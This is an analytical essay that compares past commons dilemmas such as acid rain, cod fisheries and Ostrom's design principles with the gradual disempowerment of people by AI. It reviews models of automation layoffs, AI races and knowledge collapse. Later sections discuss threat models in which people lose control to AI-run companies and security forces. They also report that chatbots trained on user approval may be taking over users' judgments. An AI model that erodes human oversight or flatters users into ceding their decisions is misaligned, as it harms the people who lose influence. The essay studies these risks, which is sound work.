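The Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned in 1967 that sulphur from other countries' chimneys was making Scandinavian lakes acidic. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as rain. The wind usually blows from west to east, so Britain could pollute Norway with little risk of being polluted in return. Unlike a herder on a shared pasture, Britain had no selfish reason to prevent the damage to Norway's fish.

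West Germany resisted controls on sulphur emissions until about 1982, when many Germans came to believe that their own forests were dying. In 1985 it joined some twenty other countries in promising to cut these emissions by 30 per cent. Britain and the United States refused. The forests turned out to be much healthier than people had feared, but the cuts were still worthwhile because sulphur pollution also damages lungs.

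In the United States, coal states and power companies held up legislation during the 1980s, with help from an administration that wanted more research first. In 1990, Congress limited the total sulphur that power stations could emit and issued them tradable permits, mostly for free. A company that could clean up cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that could not. Meters in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously, and any company that exceeded its permits paid an automatic fine of $2,000 a ton.

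American power stations have since cut their sulphur emissions by more than 90 per cent. The early cuts cost less than most forecasters expected, partly because cheaper rail freight let power stations burn low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Miners of high-sulphur coal lost jobs, so the law did not end the conflict between winners and losers, but it reduced the number of losers by giving power companies something valuable in return.

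### Fish stocks that recovered

Well-studied fish stocks have, on average, fared better than northern cod. In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Ray Hilborn and colleagues collected data on the stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. They found that these stocks were growing on average and had reached the usual management targets. In regions with less developed management, boats caught three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were about half as abundant.

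Governments tend to assess valuable stocks that they already intend to manage, so the surveys themselves may not be the reason those stocks do better. Canada assessed northern cod every year as the stock collapsed. The United States went beyond assessment in 2006, when Congress barred regional fishery councils from setting catch limits above what their scientific committees recommend. A decision like the Canadian minister's in 1989 would break that law. About fifty American stocks have recovered since 2000, though New England's cod has not.

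Fish stocks worldwide are in worse condition. In a 2025 review of 2,570 stocks, the UN's FAO classed 35.5 per cent as overfished, compared with about 10 per cent in 1974. FAO counts every stock once, whatever its size. Larger stocks are generally in better condition, so 77 per cent of the fish landed came from stocks that were not overfished. Regions differ widely, with 93 per cent of stocks sustainably fished in the north-east Pacific, off Alaska and Canada, but only 35 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

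### Ostrom's design principles

Some communities have managed a commons for centuries without government ministers or treaties. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Each villager's hay supply therefore limits their use of the pasture, and neighbours can check compliance by counting cows.

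At Alanya in Turkey, inshore fishers used to fight over the best fishing spots. In the 1970s they began to draw lots for starting positions each September and then move one spot along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. The rota needs no paid inspectors because fishers have a strong reason to object if they find somebody else in a good spot on their turn.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements of this kind with ones that had failed, and listed eight features that the lasting ones shared.

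| Principle | What it could mean in a village fishery |
|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries** | Everyone knows who may fish and where |
| **Rules that fit the place** | Closed seasons match the local spawning time |
| **Users help make the rules** | Fishers vote on the size of nets |
| **Monitoring** | Fishers, or wardens who answer to them, check catches |
| **Graduated penalties** | A first offence brings a warning, a fifth a ban |
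| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | An elected elder hears both sides the same week |
| **Right to organise** | The state does not overrule the village's rules |
| **Nested layers** | Villages on the same coast have a joint council |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of the principles in 2010 and concluded that the evidence supported them well. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven. For example, they separated the boundaries of the community from those of the resource, because a community may know exactly who its members are but not where its fish stock ends.

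Most of the evidence comes from small communities, and researchers may be more likely to study a commons that has survived. According to some of the studies, the principles neglect outside pressures such as markets. A village with excellent rules can still lose its fish if the price rises tenfold and trawlers arrive from elsewhere.

Some of the principles do work between governments. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits drew a clear boundary. A member that breaks the rules first gets advice and money, then a caution, and may lose privileges only after that. It is harder to see how a billion car owners could monitor one another, as the fishers of Alanya do.

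### Comparing successes and failures

| | Substitutes | Who had to change | Gain from acting alone | Monitoring | Organised losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone layer** | Ready for sprays, a few years away for cooling | A few dozen producers | Very large for the US | Good | Weak once producers could sell substitutes |
| **Acid rain** | Cleaner coal, gas, chimney filters | Hundreds of power stations | Large, through cleaner air at home | Good | Strong, until Congress gave out permits |
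| **Rebuilt American fisheries** | Other fish, for some crews | Fleets under one government | Large after some years | Good | Fishers, who later gain |
| **Northern cod** | Few other jobs | Mostly fleets under one government | Large after some years | Regular but misread | Fishers and processing plants |
| **Climate change** | Expensive until recently | Nearly everyone | Small for most countries | Very good | Very strong |
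| **Antimicrobial resistance** | Vaccines and tests, but few new drugs | Millions of prescribers and farmers | Considerable for hospitals and countries | Poor in many countries | Moderate, mainly in farming |

Good monitoring isn't enough to avert a slow disaster, since scientists measure the climate better than almost anything else in the table. Having few actors isn't enough either, since Canada controlled nearly all the fishing for northern cod and a single company dominated the supply of lead for petrol.

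Substitutes help, but their development depends on policy. Chemical companies worked much harder on replacements once they expected limits on CFCs, just as solar panels became cheap after governments started buying them. A substitute can also go unused for decades. General Motors knew in 1921 that alcohol stopped engines from knocking, but fuel companies added lead to gasoline instead.

The most important factor seems to be whether the companies able to block a measure can make money from it, or at least avoid large losses. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and General Motors turned against leaded petrol once it needed lead-free fuel. A coal mine would have nothing to sell if coal use ended. National self-interest also helps to explain the speed of the ozone treaty, but it did not save the cod, because the gains from protecting them would come years after the job losses.

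Six cases are too few to show how much each of five conditions matters, especially when whoever scores them already knows how they ended. The ozone case scores well on nearly every condition, so its success would fit almost any theory of which conditions matter.

### What selection does to a success rate

Neither Adams's list nor a list of late responses can show how often people avert slow disasters. Suppose societies face 100 real slow hazards and avert 60 of them, a success rate of 60 per cent, and that there are also 100 false alarms. A historian of failures describes 30 of the disasters that happened and 10 that people averted, which suggests a success rate of 25 per cent. A critic of doomsayers lists 30 averted disasters, 50 false alarms and only 4 disasters that happened, so 95 per cent of the predicted disasters on that list never came.

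It can also be hard to tell an averted disaster from a false alarm. Companies and governments spent some $300 billion on the year 2000 problem, the fear that old computers would misread the date, and very little went wrong. Schubert counts this as a prevented disaster. But countries such as Italy that prepared late also had few serious failures, which suggests part of the danger was exaggerated.

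The count also depends on when it is made and which countries it covers. Northern cod was a plain failure in 1995 and looks somewhat better now that the stock has grown. Smoking has declined for decades in many rich countries while tobacco deaths continued to rise elsewhere, so counting only rich countries would make the response to smoking look better than it has been.

One reader who replied to Schubert suggested checking how a representative sample of warnings turned out, but thought this would be hard. The sample would have to come from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every hazard that national science academies warned about in the 1970s. Even that sample would provide little evidence about the very worst disasters. Adams could list nuclear war among the catastrophes that never happened partly because, if it had happened, there might have been no survivors to write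 such a list.

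## Whether gradual disempowerment by AI is a commons dilemma

A government that has let its cod stock collapse can still close the fishery, and unhappy voters can replace that government. Gradual disempowerment would weaken this ability to respond, because people would lose influence over companies, governments and culture. An enforced agreement might prevent disempowerment, depending on whether all the firms and countries involved would gain from restraint.

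### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this.

People steer companies and governments on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying, because both depend on their work and money. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour, so companies have to sell to people and hire them. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

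If AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence shrink. A strike has little force when the employer can manage without the strikers, and a household without wages has less to spend. In the fourth step, AI systems follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. For example, companies already test which content keeps users hooked, and AI could test far more of it.

In the fifth step, losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grow rich through automation can lobby for rules that allow more of it. Attempts to compensate for these losses may also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In the last step, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a milder version,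 they stay comfortable or even get richer, but have less and less say in what happens.

None of this requires an AI system to disobey its owner or seek power. Historians and economists can compare the early steps with past cases, but the later steps have no precedent, because no society has run without most of its people's work.

### Building AI and adopting it

A handful of companies and governments decide whether to build more capable AI, but millions of employers, officials and households decide whether to let AI do what people do now. Firms could go on replacing staff with existing models even if a treaty stopped the development of new ones, and a country that builds no AI can buy it from abroad. Winning the race to build AI safely would not prevent gradual disempowerment either, because the process can start with AI that does exactly what its owners ask.

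Either decision is a commons dilemma only if each actor depletes a shared resource for its own gain and all of them would be better off if all held back. Three recent papers, all about adoption, propose consumer spending, professional expertise and general knowledge as the shared resource.

### Consumer spending and the layoff trap

Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays off staff slightly reduces the revenue of every firm that sold to them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model *N* identical firms that each choose what fraction *a* of their jobs to automate. Each automated job saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, which adds a cost of ½*ka*² for each job the firm started with. Each automated job also reduces spending on the firms' products by *ℓ*, and the firms share that loss equally.

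Per original job, automation therefore changes a firm's profit by

*sa* − ½*ka*² − (*ℓ*/*N*) × (the sum of all firms' fractions, including its own).

The firm cannot change what the others do. From its own point of view, automating a little more brings in *s*, costs *ka* and loses *ℓ*/*N* in sales, so it stops at

*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at

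*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose a worker's wage is 1 and AI does the same job for 0.3, so *s* is 0.7. Dismissed workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages from other jobs or benefits, which leaves each of them 0.7 poorer. They spend half their income on these firms' products, so *ℓ* is 0.35. With *k* at 1 and ten firms, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.035, or 66.5 per cent of its jobs. The best rate for all the firms together is 35 per cent.

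| | No automation | 35% automated | 66.5% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in profit per original job** | None | +6.1% of a wage | +1.2% of a wage |
| **Workers' total income** | 100 | 75.5 | 53.5 |

By competing, the firms lose four fifths of the profit they could have made from automation, and workers lose almost twice as much income. A firm that alone went back to automating 35 per cent would end up worse off than if nobody had automated, by 3.8 per cent of a wage per job. Its best choice is the same whatever the others do. An agreement among five of the ten firms would help only partly, because those five would still automate 52.5 per cent.

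All the firms in the model foresee the damage, so better forecasts would not change their behaviour. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated job would change it, if the tax equals the loss that automating the job causes to other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the example, this tax is 31.5 per cent of a wage. A proportional tax on profits doesn't work, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales but doesn't change the gain from automating one more job. Retraining helps to the extent that it returns dismissed workers to well-paid jobs, which lowers *ℓ*.

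#### What the result depends on

The basic model has one industry and one period, with fixed wages and owners who spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions, and the gap remains. If owners spent half their profits on the products, the ten firms would still automate 63.6 per cent of jobs. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm automates more to win customers from the others, and the gains cancel out when they all do this.

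The most important assumption is that dismissed workers do not fully recover their income. If they found better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending and firms would automate too little. In the past, workers who lost their jobs have typically suffered large, lasting income losses, although earlier technologies eventually created new and better-paid work.

The model also measures gains and losses in money. A job produces the same output whether a person or an AI does it, so automation does not reduce the amount of goods. When spending falls, prices fall, and buyers get the same goods for less. The table includes the lost wages and profits but not this benefit, so it overstates the harm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar problem in their extension to more productive AI.

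They also concede that layoffs by early 2026 had been too small to produce the falling profits their model predicts during mass layoffs.

Even if the model is right, it covers income, not influence. Insurance that replaced all lost wages would reduce *ℓ* to zero and end the layoff trap. People would then have money to spend, but without jobs they could not strike, and they would depend on whoever paid the insurance.

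### Expertise and general knowledge

In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) treats a profession's experts as a shared pool. Any firm can hire from it, but somebody has to train the next generation. A firm that replaces its junior staff with AI keeps all the savings, while the loss of future experts is shared by every firm that later needs experienced staff.

Suppose a trainee auditor costs a firm €150,000 in salary and supervision and does routine work worth €120,000, so training costs €30,000 net. A finished auditor is worth €200,000 to the profession, but only one trainee in five stays with the firm, so training one is worth an average of €40,000 to the firm, slightly more than it costs. Now suppose AI can do the same routine work for €20,000. The trainee's work is then worth only €20,000 to the firm, and the net cost of training rises to €130,000. The firm stops hiring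 trainees, although the profession would still gain €70,000 from each one.

An ageing profession can look healthy for years because the people already trained continue to do good work and catch the AI's mistakes, whereas in a fishery, smaller catches may hint at the decline. Lovett applies the argument only to professions where beginners learn by doing work that AI can take over and where school cannot replace that experience. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed. The argument also assumes that AI will continue to need expert supervision. Lovett describes the depletion of whole professions as a prediction, not an observation, though employers in the sectors most exposed to AI are already cutting entry-level jobs.

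The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, make a related argument about a community's shared knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also a little about the disease. Knowledge about the patient rewards the doctor's effort, while knowledge about the disease is a by-product that helps other doctors. If an AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor makes less effort and learns less about the disease. General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it, and in the model, advice about a particular patient is useless without it.

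As the AI's advice becomes more accurate, people's welfare therefore first rises and then falls. How far general knowledge declines depends on how strongly people react to incentives. If they cut their effort by more than 4 per cent when its reward falls by 1 per cent, general knowledge can decline until none is left, and it always does when the AI's accuracy is above a certain level. If they react less strongly, general knowledge settles at a lower level.

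The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the remedy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Agentic AI here means AI that gives advice tailored to a user's situation. The cap would be hard to set because, where people react strongly and a very large community shares its knowledge, the formulas put the best accuracy between 80 and 100 per cent of the level that causes collapse. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, so it carries no such risk.

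*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how strongly people react, and that the basic model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption is already doubtful in science, where AI has helped researchers design new proteins. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI does add general knowledge, some general knowledge survives even a collapse.

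The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have continued the same discussions in private chats, in which case the knowledge still exists but is no longer public.

The word "commons" covers two kinds of goods here. Experts are a common-pool resource, because an auditor who works for one firm isn't available to another. General knowledge is a public good, because reading an answer doesn't use it up. In both cases, the problem is that people stop supplying the good, not that they overuse it.

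### The race to build AI

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, applies the commons reading to AI development as well. Dasdan lists five conditions for a "structural tragedy":

- There are several independent actors.
- Each actor's choice can harm the others.
- Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if all cooperated.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

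The middle three conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma, and Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five. The harm to others and the difficulty of enforcement are plain enough, but there are reasons to doubt each of the other three.

An essay called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes that building is always the better choice. In its model, two countries each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither does, nothing changes. A country that wins the race and stays in control of its AI gains *W* at the other's expense. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both countries suffer a disaster worth *D*, a negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss of *W* cancel out.

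A country that builds alone can expect

(1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|.

This is worse than the zero it gets if neither builds once

*q* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The table shows what one country can expect when *W* is 10 and *D* is −90.

| | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither builds** | 0 | 0 |
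| **It builds alone** | 5 | −10 |
| **Only the other builds** | −14 | −26 |
| **Both build** | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5 per cent, each country does better by building whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent it is a stag hunt, because a country prefers to build only if the other does. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 44 per cent likely to hold back too. In that case neither country needs to be threatened with punishment to keep an agreement, but each needs to be able to check what the other is doing.

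The essay's title goes further than its model, which still gives a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low. The result depends on how high decision-makers believe the risk is. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put it at 10 per cent or more, but other leaders have given no number. The level of risk at which the prisoner's dilemma ends also depends on how much a leader wants to win. A reader of the essay suggested that someone who hopes superintelligent AI will save them from dying of old age may accept a much larger risk.

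Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for RAND, an American research institute. In their model one of two countries is certain to build AI that can replace human thinking in nearly all important tasks, and each can either proceed carefully or rush. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either rushes, both bear a cost *c* from the added danger. A careful country has a probability *x*, less than one half, of beating a rival that rushes. Rushing is the better choice whatever the other does if

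(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 per cent. Rushing against a careful rival is then worth an extra 20. If the shared harm is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 30, both can safely be careful as long as each trusts the other to be. But once one rushes, both face the danger anyway, so the other does better to rush too. Abraham and colleagues therefore also recommend ways for countries to verify what their rivals are doing.

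We can learn little about gradual disempowerment from these models, because in them the danger is a single event that occurs when somebody builds the AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe what could happen over the following years, even if nobody loses control of a system. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model combines the gains from developing AI with the gains from using it. A verified pause would give people more time, but a company could still replace its call centre with the AI it already has.

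### Owners and governments that gain

The condition that everyone would be better off with restraint is also doubtful. In the layoff example, owners gain and workers lose as automation rises from zero to 35 per cent. Both lose as it rises further, to 66.5 per cent. So even in a model built to show a shared loss, more than half of the automation benefits owners at workers' expense.

The example also leaves out the companies that sell the AI. They earn money from every automated job and would lose money from any restraint. Governments can also gain, through cheaper administration, wider surveillance and AI officials that never refuse an order. None of them is waiting for others to cooperate, so they are more like the fossil fuel industry in climate politics than like free riders.

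Kulveit and colleagues would reply that owners eventually lose too. They cite the English landowners who were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. If AI-run companies outcompete the people who nominally own them, everyone alive would have gained from restraint. But the landowners' decline took generations, and a sixty-year-old investor who can expect to profit from automation for life has little reason to hold back because of harm that comes later.

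If the conflict is distributive, the people who stand to lose have to outvote the winners, buy them out or get a share of the gains. In climate politics, their position may strengthen over time, since more property owners have a reason to organise as the damage grows. With AI it would weaken, because workers who lose their wages also lose the money for campaigns and the power to strike. They can therefore bargain for much more before automation than after it.

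### Rulers who no longer need citizens

A commons dilemma needs several actors, but the political part of the argument for gradual disempowerment would hold with only one. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend the vote. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with AI-run industry and automated security forces would need much less from the population.

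Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can keep the army and the elite loyal without taxing anyone else. Such a ruler doesn't have to compete with other countries or wait for them to do the same. In the layoff model, a single firm that owned the whole industry would bear the entire loss of demand, so it would automate only 35 per cent. A monopoly ends the layoff trap, but citizens are in the most danger when a single company or ministry controls their country's AI.

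The comparison with oil is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Institutions can evidently survive long after a government has come to need some of its people less. But Norway still has human soldiers, judges and tax officials, and nobody knows how well elections would protect people if it didn't.

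On this view, the remedy is to keep some powers out of any one person's reach, for instance by requiring human officers and judges where their refusal would matter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind states in which people have less power. Competition between countries therefore makes the remedy harder to maintain, although the problem can start without such competition.

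### Whether loyal AI assistants would solve it

Some AI safety researchers think the problem would largely disappear if everyone had an AI that faithfully served their interests. Ryan Greenblatt took this view in an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He guessed that they thought people would lose influence even if everyone had such an AI, rather than doubting that everyone would get one, and one of them confirmed this.

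The author was not certain, though, and said the answer depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time. Countries in an arms race might use AI diplomats to negotiate a way out, or the diplomats might invent cleverer threats. The author also imagined monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have loyal human representatives. The representatives understand everything that is happening, but the city's economy grows much faster than the monkeys' wealth, and rising taxes and rents eventually force the monkeys out.

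Whether AI assistants could solve the problem depends on which of the models above applies. In a stag hunt, it might be enough for assistants to inspect each other's plans and make believable promises. That would not be enough in the layoff trap, where an AI loyal to one firm's owner would recommend automating 66.5 per cent because that is the owner's best choice. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that AI agents bargaining for individual workers fail too, since much of the damage falls on rival firms outside the negotiation. The assistants would have to bind their owners to an agreement, and a court or government would still have to enforce it. If a ruler no longer needed citizens, an AI loyal to that ruler would leave the citizens worse off while benefiting the ruler.

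### Remedies that pull against each other

| If the main problem is that ... | Then the remedy is ... |
|---|---|
| **Firms ignore the sales that others lose** | A tax on each automated job, and retraining |
| **Firms stop training beginners** | Training that a whole profession requires and pays for |
| **People stop adding to general knowledge** | Better sharing of what they learn, and perhaps less accurate AI advice |
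| **Countries gain by building AI whatever others do** | Penalties for building it |
| **Countries build AI because they distrust each other** | Inspections |
| **Owners and governments gain from automation** | Outvoting them, buying them out or sharing ownership, while workers still have leverage |
| **Rulers no longer need citizens** | Limits on automated armies, police and courts |

Several of these can be true at once. The commons reading is most convincing for competing firms, which may automate faster than is good even for themselves, and for professions that rely on training somebody else paid for. It is least convincing for governments that stop depending on their people, the step that would make the loss of influence hard to reverse, because a single government can take that step alone and may want to.

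A remedy for one problem can worsen another. The best tax in the layoff example would bring the government about 11 per cent of a wage for every job that existed before automation. The government could spend the money on retraining, but it would also have a source of income that does not depend on people's work. Inspections strict enough to stop a secret AI project would give a few governments detailed knowledge of the most capable systems and power over them. Citizens would need protection against those governments before the inspections began.

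## Which causes of delay are present in the spread of AI

Free riding and distributive conflict delayed action on the older harms, and both are likely in the spread of AI. Other causes of delay, such as poor measurement, also seem to be present, but most of the evidence is less than two years old.

| | Climate change | Northern cod | Antibiotic resistance | Spread of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free riding** | Real, but explains less than organised opposition | Serious before 1977 | Strong for patients, weaker for hospitals | Likely between firms and between countries |
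| **Time until the worst damage** | Decades | A few years | Years to decades | Unknown, possibly years |
| **Who loses from limits** | Fossil fuel producers | Fishers and processing plants | Mainly farming | AI companies, and employers and governments that save money |
| **Measurement** | Very good | Regular but misread | Patchy | Good for what AI can do, poor for human influence |
| **Shifting baselines** | Some evidence | Strong evidence from other fisheries | Little studied | Plausible, but too early to tell |
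| **Benefit of carrying on** | Cheap energy | Jobs and food | Lives saved | Cheaper, faster work and advice |

### Measuring human influence

Scientists could count cod, though badly, but nobody measures human influence as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence, but only as conceptual shorthand. Kulveit and colleagues suggested more concrete indicators, and data exist for a few of these or for something close to them.

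| Indicator | Data in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Workers' share of income** | Quarterly figures going back decades |
| **Jobs for beginners** | Payroll records |
| **Lay-offs that employers blame on AI** | Monthly counts in the US |
| **Personal judgments left to chatbots** | A study of one company's chatbot |
| **Share of major company decisions that AI makes** | No regular figures |
| **Money that AI systems spend unsupervised** | No regular figures |
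| **AI's part in writing laws and in policing** | Scattered examples |

American workers received 52.8 per cent of business income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A broader Commerce Department measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

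About seven of the eleven percentage points that workers' share of income has lost since 2000 were gone long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The Bureau's figure was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (chart in Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the fall comes from automation, weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

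The labour share can also fall without anyone losing a job. If workers earn 55 out of a total income of 100 and an investment boom adds 5 to profits, their share drops to 52.4 per cent even though their pay hasn't changed. The share can stay level while people lose their influence, because an official who approves whatever the AI recommends still draws a salary.

Jobs for beginners may be a better early sign. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University found in American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Rising interest rates also hurt hiring in those years, but they are a less likely explanation because the study compared jobs within the same firms. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, sees signs that AI is replacing younger workers in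 some sectors but "relatively little displacement" overall, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

Announced lay-offs are similarly modest in scale. US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, more than twice the number for all of 2025, according to the Taiwanese business news report *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). The cuts attributed to AI amount to fewer than one American job in a thousand, and only 1,265 of them were announced in October. Employers report the reasons themselves, and some may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales.

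*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on delegated judgment. It used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for those that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgments or take over personal decisions. Some users spent hours asking for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and appeared to send them unchanged. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, came up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But if a service has 800 million conversations a week, even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 400,000 such conversations every week.

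Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment. Their method examines single chats and mostly detects the potential for harm. It could not show whether a bank or ministry had handed over its decisions to AI.

Canada counted its cod because one department set the quota and needed a number. Humanity has no department with a similar need to track how much it delegates to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or explicit goals, and that it can lose control through many local decisions to delegate, which are often reasonable individually. A hospital that lets AI schedule its nurses, for example, has no reason to report this to anyone.

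### Who gains now and who pays later

American corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 per cent, in the second quarter of 2026, while the labour share fell. AI accounts for only part of this, but the people who gain are easy to identify, since the richest tenth of American households own almost three quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent. Barr thinks who gains from AI depends largely on competition. If many companies offer AI cheaply, small businesses and their staff could gain as well, but if a few dominate, most of the gains will go to their owners.

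The likely losers are harder to organise. Some are young people who were not hired and cannot tell whether AI was the reason. Others still have their jobs, use AI every day and would lose influence only later.

Discounting may matter less here than in climate policy. At the 4.3 per cent rate in Nordhaus's model, damage a century away counts for 1.5 per cent of its full value today, while damage ten years away counts for 66 per cent. If AI causes people to lose their influence within a decade or two, a government can't dismiss the loss as too distant, but it can more easily doubt that the loss will happen.

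The industry has organised early, as Olson would expect of a small group with much to lose. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Several large technology companies had also wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. The companies are also divided. For example, Anthropic endorsed a Californian safety law that others opposed. But unlike oil companies, whose political position weakens as solar power gets cheaper, AI companies have more money to spend on politics as AI takes over more work.

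### Whether reliance becomes normal before anyone judges it

Sharma and colleagues found that, in feedback users sent to Anthropic, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had more approving ratings than average. Companies train chatbots partly on such ratings, so they may be teaching chatbots to take over more of users' judgments. These conversations also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, because the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

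Reliance is not always a loss. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who use satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. They still choose where to go. A person who lets a chatbot decide whether to end a friendship gives up something more important. Some users, including one who wrote "It wasn't me", later regretted the messages they had sent.

A shifting baseline in Pauly's sense takes a generation. ChatGPT is four years old, and most working adults remember doing their jobs without it. People can get used to a change much faster, as Moore and colleagues found with unusual weather, but nobody has yet followed a group of AI users long enough to see whether their standards change. The first good test may be students who have never written an essay without AI, because they have nothing to compare it with.

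AI's benefits make the loss of influence harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues expect that in the milder form of disempowerment, strong growth and apparent prosperity could mask the shift in power. Fossil fuels and antibiotics brought large benefits too. But inshore fishers eventually pulled up empty nets, and patients can find that a drug no longer works. AI services may keep improving for people who are losing influence, and someone who gets a finished report from a one-sentence request will probably feel more capable than before.

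### The case that people will push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, but Jedlička also expects feedback in the other direction, because people who feel that AI threatens their freedom may resist it and those who lose work may organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

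Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently. People's reactions to the mere prospect of advanced AI might also become strong enough to redirect its development, a point Jedlička calls the "social singularity". Schubert similarly argues that predicting a disaster can help to prevent it.

The objection is a good one for the next few years, while workers can still strike, but it is weaker for later stages, when Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to be able to prevent a revolt. Opposition can also fail, as the machine-breakers' did, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias, since the societies that escaped earlier traps are no assurance that we will escape this one. The predicted conflict between people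 who live off AI and people it displaces is a distributive conflict, the kind that has delayed climate policy for decades.

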